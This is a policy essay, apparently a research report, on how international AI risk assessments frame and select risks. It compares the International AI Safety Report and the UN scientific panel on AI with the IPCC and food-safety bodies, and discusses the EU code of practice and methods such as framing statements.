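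The United States declined to back the new edition in February 2026, Bengio confirmed, although it had commented on earlier drafts and its Department of Commerce had appeared in the 2025 edition. Nobody outside the government seems to know why. The government may have disliked the content or been avoiding international commitments, since it had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The department did not respond to a journalist's questions about the decision.

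Under the IPCC's rules, the US government could have held up the summary until other governments agreed to remove whatever it disliked. The Safety Report kept its text but lost the support of the US, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Which outcome is worse depends on what the report is for. A company's engineers can use a finding that the US hasn't endorsed, but diplomats will find it harder to base an agreement on one.

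The United States opposed the UN panel even earlier. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition.

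The United States objected to the UN's involvement in AI, even though the panel can't regulate anything and had not yet written anything. The panel's promise not to prescribe policy therefore did not reassure the United States. It may have done more to reassure the other 117 countries, though many of them had supported the idea of the panel from the start.

At the meeting, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI expertise and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Britain wanted the panel's members to publish their working procedures. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee because of reported links to state institutions, including a large bank. Governments that can't edit a report have more reason to fight over who writes it and what its authors consider important.

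The panel's independence may also explain the directives in its first report. IPCC delegates often challenge a sentence for being "policy-prescriptive", sometimes sincerely and sometimes because they dislike its implications. One of them would almost certainly have objected to the statement that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer AI, but the UN panel had no such delegates. Its members could have caught the sentence themselves, though experts who agree that a measure is necessary are less likely to notice that they are recommending it.

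The kind of consensus experts seek also affects what a report says. De Pryck and Hulme's collection distinguishes between a consensus that keeps only what everyone accepts and one that gives room to several views. A group that uses the narrower kind tends to drop or soften anything contentious, even when no government asks it to. The UN panel could choose the broader kind and report its disagreements, since no member has to endorse every point. The Safety Report's chair could do so even more easily, but readers of that report depend heavily on one person's judgement about which disagreements deserve space.

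### What abstaining from recommendations protected

Leaving the choice of policy to governments helped the IPCC keep nearly all of them participating for more than 30 years, including some that depend on income from oil. In *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine contributors and concluded that the panel has always had two tasks, to survey the science and to convey its significance to governments. The second task would have been much harder if the panel had told Saudi Arabia to stop pumping oil.

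But governments that take part don't necessarily accept the results. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the report on 1.5 °C but stated that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report, because they feared others would use it to demand stricter action.

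The IPCC also could not control how campaigners used the same report. *Communications* (2022), a study of how the panel presents its work, traces the claim that the world had "12 years" to prevent a climate catastrophe to an article in *The Guardian*. The newspaper based this on two statements in the report, which did not describe a sudden threshold after 12 years. Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement adopted the deadline, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN's environment programme. Some climate scientists criticised it, but the IPCC issued no official clarification.

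The panel's restraint made this harder to deal with. It trains its spokespeople to avoid anything that might sound like advocacy, and correcting a popular slogan that supported climate action could easily have looked like opposing it. By staying silent, the panel let campaigners use its authority to support their version.

Government approval of the IPCC's summaries can also help people who challenge governments. Civil society groups have begun to cite the summaries as evidence when they sue governments over climate policy. The approval process makes this evidence more useful because the government they are suing may have agreed to every line.

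## Whether framing changes what readers and governments do

Governments spent three days in Berlin arguing over four figures, presumably because they expected people to use them, but they may have been wrong. A report's framing can change a law only if it changes which dangers people pay attention to, that attention changes which policies they support, and their support changes what legislators do. If the engineer's headings are "the crossing" and "the bend", the parents may worry more about the crossing but still prefer speeding fines. Or they may all want to move the crossing and find that the council has no money. If each step succeeded half the time, only one report in eight would change a law.

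### Do warnings of extinction distract people from other harms?

Critics often complain that talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, distracts people from harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

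Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

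| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
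| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them had been false, about three would have passed the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

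The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7 per cent of the scale. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not reappear in the larger third one. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract the public from bias.

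Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about assessment reports because it tested what happens when people read about an additional danger, while a narrow scope rule removes dangers. Participants could still remember what they had heard about bias elsewhere, but an official reading a report may have no other source. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister who spends more on one has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

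A closer test would give some officials the 2025 list of thirteen risks and others the 2026 list of eight, and ask both groups to divide a budget. Researchers would also need to check that the officials understood what they read. Governments approve every line of the IPCC's summaries, but *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British parliamentarians underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak. It also says that surprisingly little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the summaries' key messages.

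### Does concern turn into support for a policy?

The evidence on this step is thinner. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to picture themselves in the story. Trippenbach and colleagues say that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that they confirmed this by testing messages on 1,063 people. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI governance, so they have a practical reason to find out what works, but also a stake in the answer.

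Their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that most people already think immediate harms are more likely. It also bears on the charge of stealth advocacy, because someone who wanted to use the 2026 International AI Safety Report to rally voters behind regulation would probably have led with jobs and teenage loneliness, but its chapter on risks starts with crime and weapons.

But a worried person may not know what to support. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might want retraining, a tax on AI companies or a ban, and the fear alone doesn't determine which. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance and policies in their second experiment, but their article focuses on how people rate the risks. Neither study shows that putting a danger under one heading instead of another changes which law people want.

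### What governments do with the IPCC's reports

Governments have had the IPCC's reports for more than 30 years, so it is easier to see how they use them. Hector Pollitt and colleagues examined this in a 2024 article in *npj Climate Action*. New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* summarises their conclusion that policymakers typically use the reports to justify climate action, not to design it. The reports on limiting climate change should be the most useful for design, but the working group that produces them gets little media coverage and rarely features in policy documents. The summary gives no counts and doesn't explain how the researchers measured this, so it supports the general pattern but not any estimate of its size.

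Counting citations would not be enough to show whether framing changes what governments do, because governments cite research for different reasons. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, a study based on 10,846 policy documents, repeats a distinction between three of these reasons. A government may apply a finding directly to solve a problem, change its thinking because of the finding, or cite it to support a position. For example, a ministry might quote the IPCC on the first page of a bill but take the bill's tax rate from the treasury's own model. The citation would be counted even though the ministry used the IPCC only to support its position.

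This pattern is roughly what one would expect from how the IPCC presents its work. In *Political Context*, Lidskog and Sundqvist describe the IPCC as a strong scientific voice for the necessity of climate action that avoids giving firm political advice. Governments that want to act can cite the IPCC on the need for action, but they will find little political advice in its work.

Pollitt and colleagues also argue that the IPCC's scenarios, despite the attempt to avoid prescription, in effect prescribe a policy. Nearly all the models behind them treat a single global carbon price as the ideal policy and count anything else as a loss of efficiency. This is a serious criticism of the scenarios, but it is hard to reconcile with Pollitt and colleagues' other conclusion, that governments rarely consult the reports when they design policy. If that is right, the reports can't be doing much to push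 governments towards a carbon price. Economists in finance ministries may well favour one because they use similar models, but that would be an effect of the models rather than of the IPCC's framing. Pollitt and colleagues also have an interest in the shortcomings of existing models, because they offer a rival one.

If AI reports follow the same pattern, their choice of risks will matter more than their lists of responses. A government that needs a reason to act on cyberattacks can find one in either report. It may then write a law without looking at the chapter on risk management.

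### How speakers used the UN report in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the UN panel's report came out. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The General Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue in the same resolution, and one speaker said, "The panel provides the evidence, the dialogue provides the direction."

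Some speakers used the evidence to argue for particular policies. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' safety session, *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, cited the finding that 118 countries are not meaningfully involved in the main international discussions of AI governance. She combined this with figures on the concentration of computing power to argue for "minimal viable interoperability", in which countries keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Another speaker could have used the same figures to argue for a global fund or for breaking up the largest companies.

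Other proposals relied less on the report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Secretary-General Guterres called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The panel had drawn no confident conclusions about AI's environmental effects, so he must have had other reasons for the call.

Of the first eight government statements in the second afternoon's plenary, only the EU's mentioned the panel, and it praised the panel's work without citing a finding. The other seven came from Germany, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Eight speakers are a small part of the meeting, and ministries often write such statements in advance. But several of the eight asked for infrastructure, skills and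 finance, and Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance".

Governments had wanted capacity-building before the panel's report existed. In the six months of consultations before the meeting, they were the only group to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' summary then listed four areas of emerging agreement, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise and its wide-ranging implications; the divides between countries; human rights and the protection of children; and international cooperation, for which the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform". None of the four mentions loss of control or the "catastrophic outcomes" in the panel's report.

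This suggests that delegates took from the report what suited their existing priorities. It isn't conclusive, because a list of agreed points will leave out the most contentious warnings even if those warnings changed some minds. Participants at a later expert meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, credited the panel with giving the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. If they are right, the report widened the UN's attention, but there is little sign yet that it changed what any government supports.

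### How four risks became mandatory in the EU

The last step is easier to see in the EU, which has turned a list of risks into duties for companies. Its AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that these developers can follow to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, which its drafters expected to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

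A company that signs must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each one, the company must test the model, normally with help from outside evaluators, and set measurable levels of risk. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

Companies have more discretion over everything else. They must draw up a list of other possible risks, using examples such as discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power, and then decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names. If weaker models do the same, the company can argue that the problem isn't specific to advanced capabilities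 and leave it out of the full assessment, whereas it must include biological weapons however remote it considers the danger.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks. The second draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters made risk levels "mandatory only for selected systemic risks" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they reasoned that developers don't know about many of the ways people use general-purpose models, so the companies that build products on those models should be responsible for fundamental rights.

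That is a fair argument about a hiring tool, but it also applies to cyberattacks, since the developer doesn't know who will misuse the model for those either. The argument also assumes that other rules will bind downstream companies. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Both sides thought the list of risks would have practical effects. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that developers who had not selected an optional risk could refuse to give other companies information about it. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* objected to the mandatory risks, arguing that having to assess them would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

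Critics of the code's drafters used the International AI Safety Report against them in this dispute. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT, a digital rights group, pointed out that the report's 2025 edition recognised privacy and environmental risks as systemic, while the draft made privacy optional and omitted the environment. This argument depends partly on the word "systemic", which the report and the AI Act use in different senses. CDT could not have cited bias in the same way, because the report listed it under malfunctions. The final code includes the environment among its optional examples, but this doesn't show that CDT's argument or the report was the reason.

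### Influence or common cause?

A government that fears a risk may commission a report on it and also pass a law against it. The law will then seem to result from the report even if nobody read it. In a hypothetical group of 20 governments, 10 are already worried about AI when a new report comes out. Eight of the worried governments cite the report, and four of those eight pass a law. Of the two worried governments that don't cite it, one passes a law. Among the 10 that aren't worried, two cite the report and none passes a law. Overall, four of the 10 governments that cite the report legislate, compared with one of the 10 that don't, so the report appears to lead to legislation. But among the worried governments, half legislate whether they cite it or not.

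*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the claim that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which in turn made people more worried about where AI was heading.

The dates suggest that the EU's code and the International AI Safety Report may have taken their priorities from the same discussions. The code bases its four mandatory risks on "international approaches" and on recital 110 of the AI Act, and does not name the report in that passage. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim version of the report appeared, and the Bletchley Declaration had already singled out similar risks in November 2023.

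The report and the code also had people in common. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the code's safety chapter, and Daniel Privitera, one of the interim report's leading writers, was a vice-chair of the same group. This makes some influence likely. But if the report's framing had determined the code's, discrimination should have regained its place in the code after January 2025, when Bengio's first full edition of the report gave bias eight pages. The code's third draft, two months later, still made considering discrimination optional.

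The code may even have influenced the report. The 2026 edition appeared seven months after the code, so it can't have shaped the code's choice of risks. It has sections on all four mandatory risks, and four of the six subjects it dropped (bias, privacy, the environment and market concentration) closely resemble ones that the code leaves to companies' judgement. But Bengio and colleagues may have independently reached the same view as the EU's drafters about which risks belong to frontier AI.

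Laws in California and China are more likely examples of influence. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants discussed the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which draw on both the state's expert report and the International AI Safety Report. They also noted that the Safety Report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. The summary doesn't name the speakers or quote the legal texts, so these links still need to be verified.

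The Chinese example is still the stronger evidence. Lawmakers might worry about biological weapons without reading a report, but they are less likely to choose the same three headings on their own. Researchers could compare successive drafts of the Chinese rules to see when the headings appeared and whether any company's duties changed at the same time.

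## Ways to make framing choices visible, and how well they work

If a report's headings can end up in a country's law, readers have good reason to ask why its authors chose them. In *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing* (2013), the philosophers Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott accept that scientists can't avoid framing their results, but want them to tell readers enough to work back from the frame to the evidence and see how that evidence would look in a different frame. Their example is research on voles. Prairie voles tend to form lasting pairs and montane voles don't, and the difference depends partly on how their brains respond to the hormone vasopressin. Some journalists reported this as the discovery of a monogamy gene.

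### Rules agreed before the work starts

Codex Alimentarius, the body through which governments set international food standards, says assessors should have the kind of written guidelines that the Red Book recommended. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety* (2007) call these a "risk assessment policy". Before the assessment, the officials who will later decide what to do about the risk consult the scientists and other interested parties, then write the policy. They might decide, for instance, that if nobody has tested a chemical on people, the scientists should take the highest dose that did not harm rats and divide it by 100.

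An AI risk assessment could use a fixed threshold for how likely a danger has to be before its authors issue a warning. If governments set the threshold at 2 per cent, two experts who both put the probability of a danger at 5 per cent would have to issue a warning, however much harm they thought a false alarm would do. People who found 2 per cent too cautious would know that governments had chosen it and could object to them.

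Few assessors have a policy this explicit. In *Risk-Assessment Policies: Differences Across Jurisdictions* (2008), Erik Millstone and colleagues compared food risk assessments by several governments and traced some scientific disagreements to assumptions that officials had often never written down. An explicit policy takes a lot of negotiation, and it doesn't settle disputes about anything it leaves out. In 2012 Codex members voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The EU, which bans the drug, opposed the limits even though Codex's scientific advisers had found small residues safe.

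The UN's scientific panel on AI has nobody to write such a policy for it. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. All member governments jointly decide the rules of procedure for the IPCC and IPBES, but the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the panel's rules themselves.

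An earlier proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have created a suitable body made up of a council of 40 member states and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. Governments with large AI companies might use such a council to set thresholds that suit those companies. Requiring the experts to write their own rules avoids this problem. Under the European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act must adopt rules by majority vote and review them at least every two years.

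Assessors can also publish a protocol that states which studies they will look for, how they will judge them and how they will combine the results. EFSA, the European authority that assessed glyphosate, published one for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings, in 2017 after a public consultation on a draft. In 2023 it cut the safe daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. Because EFSA had published its method more than five years earlier, critics could not easily accuse it of inventing rules to reach that result.

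They could still reject the result. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, partly because it doubted that the immune effects seen in mice indicated any harm to people. Readers can use a protocol to see where two bodies disagree, but not to determine which is right.

AI assessors can't spend five years on one question, but they could write a two-page protocol. The Safety Report already has part of one. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report's authors don't require sources to be peer-reviewed, but choose sources for their originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. A protocol could also specify how much weight to give a company's tests of its own model. Otherwise, two authors could apply the same criteria to the same test and disagree about whether to cite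 it.

### What the authors left out

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, publishes with each review a list of studies that readers might expect to find but that the reviewers excluded, with a reason for each. For decades, American agencies that wrote environmental impact statements also had to explain briefly why they had dropped an alternative from detailed study.

Listing the risks they excluded would take AI assessors little work, because they already know which candidates they discussed. The UN panel does this for military AI. The main danger is that the reasons given for exclusions will be uninformative. "Outside the scope" only repeats the decision, whereas "we had no time" is embarrassing but stops readers from taking the omission as reassurance. Assessors also can't list a risk that none of them thought of, so they would need to let outsiders suggest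 additions. A list also makes it easier for campaigners to attack the exclusions they disagree with, which may be why authors prefer a footnote.

For the risks that remain, authors can sort the same evidence in more than one way. Climate scientists do this when they compare greenhouse gases. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down much sooner, so the comparison depends on the period considered. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC counted a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and as 84 over 20 years. It also acknowledged that the choice of measure involves value judgements.

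Suppose a farm emits 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 tonnes of methane a year. Measured by its warming effect over 100 years, the methane counts as 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 36 per cent of the farm's total. Over 20 years it counts as 840 tonnes, or 63 per cent. If a minister sees only one of these figures, it will probably determine whether they start with carbon dioxide from the tractors or methane from the cows.

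Both figures were printed, but governments adopted the 100-year figure for their emissions accounts under the Paris Agreement, so most people who read those accounts never see the other. Governments had a good reason to settle on one, since countries can't compare totals that they calculate differently. When authors offer two frames, someone who uses their work later will usually pick one.

The AI reports could offer several taxonomies without getting longer. If the Safety Report tagged every finding online by cause, by victim and by who could act on it, a child protection official could find the passage on suicide without having to guess that it comes under human autonomy. Tagging eight chapters would take one person perhaps a few weeks. The tags would help officials who search the report, but not those who read only the summary, which still has to present the findings in one order.

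### Conditional findings and maps of policies

A conditional finding makes the goal visible by stating it in the "if" clause, but one such finding is rarely enough, as the dispute over open-weight models shows. If a government wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, it does better when developers keep the weights private. If it wants local developers to adapt AI to their own hospitals and farms, it does better when the weights are open. A report that included only one of these findings would be accurate but would still favor one side. The United Nations panel reports evidence on both sides, including the use of open models for crop forecasts and medical imaging in the global South.

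The "if" in a conditional finding also tends to get lost. A journalist with 400 words will probably just write that experts favour closed models. Authors can reduce this risk by putting findings that assume opposing goals in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes one has to cut the other on purpose.

Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch extend the idea to whole policies in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They start from the philosopher John Dewey's point that people can't judge a goal separately from the means of reaching it, because the means have side effects that may make the goal less attractive. For example, a government might want to ensure that no chatbot ever helps a terrorist. If it learns that this would require companies to read everyone's conversations, it may settle for a less ambitious goal. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want assessors to map several routes, each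 with its goal, policies and side effects, and to revise the map with the people who would be affected.

The IPCC came close to this in its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. It put four contrasting pathways in the summary and stated how much each relied on burning plants and burying the carbon dioxide, the technique that critics of its 2014 scenarios had objected to.

| Pathway | Main approach | Carbon dioxide buried from burning plants, by 2100 | Land for energy crops in 2050 |
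|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | People use much less energy | None | 0.2 million km² |
| P2 | Broad shift to sustainable consumption and technology | 151 billion tonnes | 0.9 million km² |
| P3 | Society develops much as it has before | 414 billion tonnes | 2.8 million km² |
| P4 | High consumption, with removal later | 1,191 billion tonnes | 7.2 million km² |

P4 requires an area of land nearly the size of Australia. A government that doubts it can find that much land can reject P4 without understanding the models. But the IPCC still chose which four pathways to show, and a route that none of the models includes won't be among them.

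AI assessors would have trouble filling in such a map. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their practical effects are rarely measured. Most rows in a map of AI policies would therefore list a goal and a policy but leave "effect" blank. The blanks are still worth publishing because they show researchers what to study. The panel plans a brief on how well governance instruments work, which would be a good place to start.

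### Dissent and review comments

Readers also benefit when a panel records disagreement, as the case of bisphenol A shows. In 2010 EFSA's experts kept the safe intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram, but one member thought the evidence too uncertain and wanted to label the limit temporary. EFSA published this minority opinion. In 2015 it lowered the limit to 4 micrograms and labelled it temporary. A company that read the minority opinion in 2010 would have had five years' warning that the limit might not last.

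The IPCC's authors reach agreement by discussion rather than by voting. Bommasani explains that they can describe alternative interpretations when they fail to agree, and that they express uncertainty in standard terms to avoid forcing a consensus. The UN panel's mandate also covers agreement and disagreement among scientists. But its members vouch only for a "broad consensus", which would be accurate whether two or 12 of the 40 objected to a finding.

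Co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, some members are more worried than the report suggests. Others may be less worried, in which case the report isn't a floor for every member. Readers can't tell how many members are in either group.

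A company that dislikes a finding can use a single recorded dissent to call the science disputed, as tobacco companies knew. Authors can limit this by stating how many members disagreed and why. If a footnote records that two of 40 members consider the evidence on persuasion too weak, a company would find it hard to present the disagreement as a major controversy.

Published review comments reveal choices that the authors may not have noticed. After each assessment, the IPCC releases the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The first volume of its sixth assessment received 78,007 comments. Answering them took the authors a great deal of time, and hardly anyone will read them all.

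The method also depends on authors taking the comments seriously. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Because the review comments were public, investigators could later establish that reviewers had questioned the passage in draft and that the authors had ignored them.

Neither AI body offers this much. Bengio and colleagues name the organisations and many of the individuals who reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, and say the writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate". They don't say what the reviewers asked for or why the writers refused any requests. The chair could start by publishing only the comments about scope and categories, with a reply to each.

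### Declared interests

Members of the UN panel must disclose their conflicts of interest, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but the panel did not publish their declarations with its first report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They want the panel to follow the medicines agency's example. They also point out that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions.

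Some panel members have interests to declare. Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology company. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who have also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a sentence, and Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture. But the panel would have had less to explain in September if it had published its members' interests in July.

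Disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice, though. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers to help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. When the advisers earned more for high estimates and kept this secret, they suggested about $20 on average. When they had to reveal it, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough.

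Readers can also overreact to disclosures. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that the doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary listed company funding rather than government funding, even when the trials were equally rigorous.

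Financial interests probably aren't the main influence on framing. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the panel emphasizes frontier AI because its most prominent members research it. Declaring shareholdings wouldn't reveal that, and most of these research agendas are already public. Tucker and colleagues disclose in their own article that one of them sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and their publisher discloses funding from the Omidyar Network, which is linked to one of the panel's donors. These disclosures are useful, but readers still have to judge the arguments for themselves.

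### Inviting the public earlier

In 1996 the US National Research Council, which had published the Red Book 13 years earlier, revised its view of how assessors should work. *Understanding Risk* recommended that the people affected help to formulate the problem at the start, and that analysis and discussion alternate from then on. It rejected the idea that experts should finish the analysis and then translate it for everyone else. As well as getting the science right, assessors have to get "the right science", which means studying the questions that people need answered.

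By this standard, the Safety Report consults people too late. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the project's scope as narrow and its set of stakeholders as limited. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 30 civil society reviewers, including the Carnegie Endowment. But these organisations commented on a consolidated draft, when it was presumably too late to restore a section on the environment.

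Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, thinks advisers should replace single answers with "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions behind each. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), he shows the results of 63 peer-reviewed studies on the risks of different energy technologies. Most of the studies report a narrow range of uncertainty, but they disagree so much that a government could find support for almost any ranking of the technologies.

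Stirling and Sue Mayer tested a way to make framing choices visible in a study of genetically modified crops in Britain. They asked 12 people from different sides of the debate to choose their own criteria, score several ways of farming under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and decide how much each criterion mattered. This produced 12 rankings and a record of why they differed. A reader could see, for instance, whether two people disagreed about the evidence or about how much wildlife matters compared with yields.

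Even a panel in a hurry can conduct 12 interviews, but someone still has to choose the 12 people. Larger exercises cost much more, and a panel that consults thousands of people and then ignores them would have done better not to consult them. The National Research Council's review of the evidence, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), found that participation usually improves decisions and makes people more willing to accept them if agencies do it well, but can do more harm than good if they do it badly.

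### A framing statement for the 2026 Safety Report

Unlike most of these methods, a framing statement doesn't take months or need the consent of governments. It is a published account of a report's framing choices, the alternatives and the reasons for each choice. The following example is invented. It covers Bengio and colleagues' decision to narrow the scope of the 2026 edition, but they neither wrote nor approved it.

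> This edition examines eight risks, down from thirteen in the previous one. We have dropped bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and added human autonomy. We chose risks that we expect to grow as AI models become more capable, because governments have little other evidence about them and because the UN's scientific panel has a wider remit. Market concentration arguably fits this rule too, but we left it to the UN panel. We have not found that the risks we left out are smaller. We considered three other rules. Keeping the 2025 list would have made the editions easier to compare, but left less space for each risk. Choosing risks by the number of people harmed so far would probably have kept bias and removed biological weapons. Choosing them by the worst possible outcome would have kept biological weapons and might have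 removed unreliable chatbots. Our choice will draw attention to the concerns of security agencies and of people who want controls on the most advanced models, and away from people who face discrimination by AI systems, people who live near data centres, writers and artists, and countries without large AI companies. We will restore a risk if the UN panel's first report does not assess it, if new evidence shows that it grows with capability, or if ten members of our advisory panel ask us to.

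The last paragraph is the most useful because outsiders can check it. Under the first condition, copyright would return in the next edition because the UN panel barely mentions it. Under the same condition, people who care about the environment could argue that the panel's few short passages on the environment don't amount to an assessment.

The real authors may have had other reasons, and the main drawback of putting them in writing is probably that the authors would have had to agree on what they were. Opponents could also quote the fourth paragraph as an admission that the report neglects victims of discrimination. And because the authors choose which alternatives to mention, they could pick weak ones that make their own rule look good. Letting the advisory panel add one alternative of its own would be a simple remedy.

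### What the two bodies have published

Britain asked the UN panel for something similar on 12 February 2026, the day the General Assembly appointed its members. The United Nations reported that the British delegate urged the members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. He said trust in the panel's independence and rigour was essential to its legitimacy.

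The panel has since explained a good deal about how it writes reports. At the June briefing, Bengio told governments that the members as a whole had chosen seven "most pressing policy-relevant themes". Members ranked the working groups they wanted to join, and could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. Bengio also said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts.

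This account is useful on who chose the topics, but it was given in a speech and doesn't explain what made a theme pressing. There was less information on Britain's other two requests. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had not explained how it ranks priorities, what counts as consensus or how it handles minority positions. That month, the panel's website had menu entries for its members, timeline, resources and frequently asked questions, but none for procedures. By November the panel had begun to publish thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so readers have even more need to know how the panel chooses the briefs' subjects.

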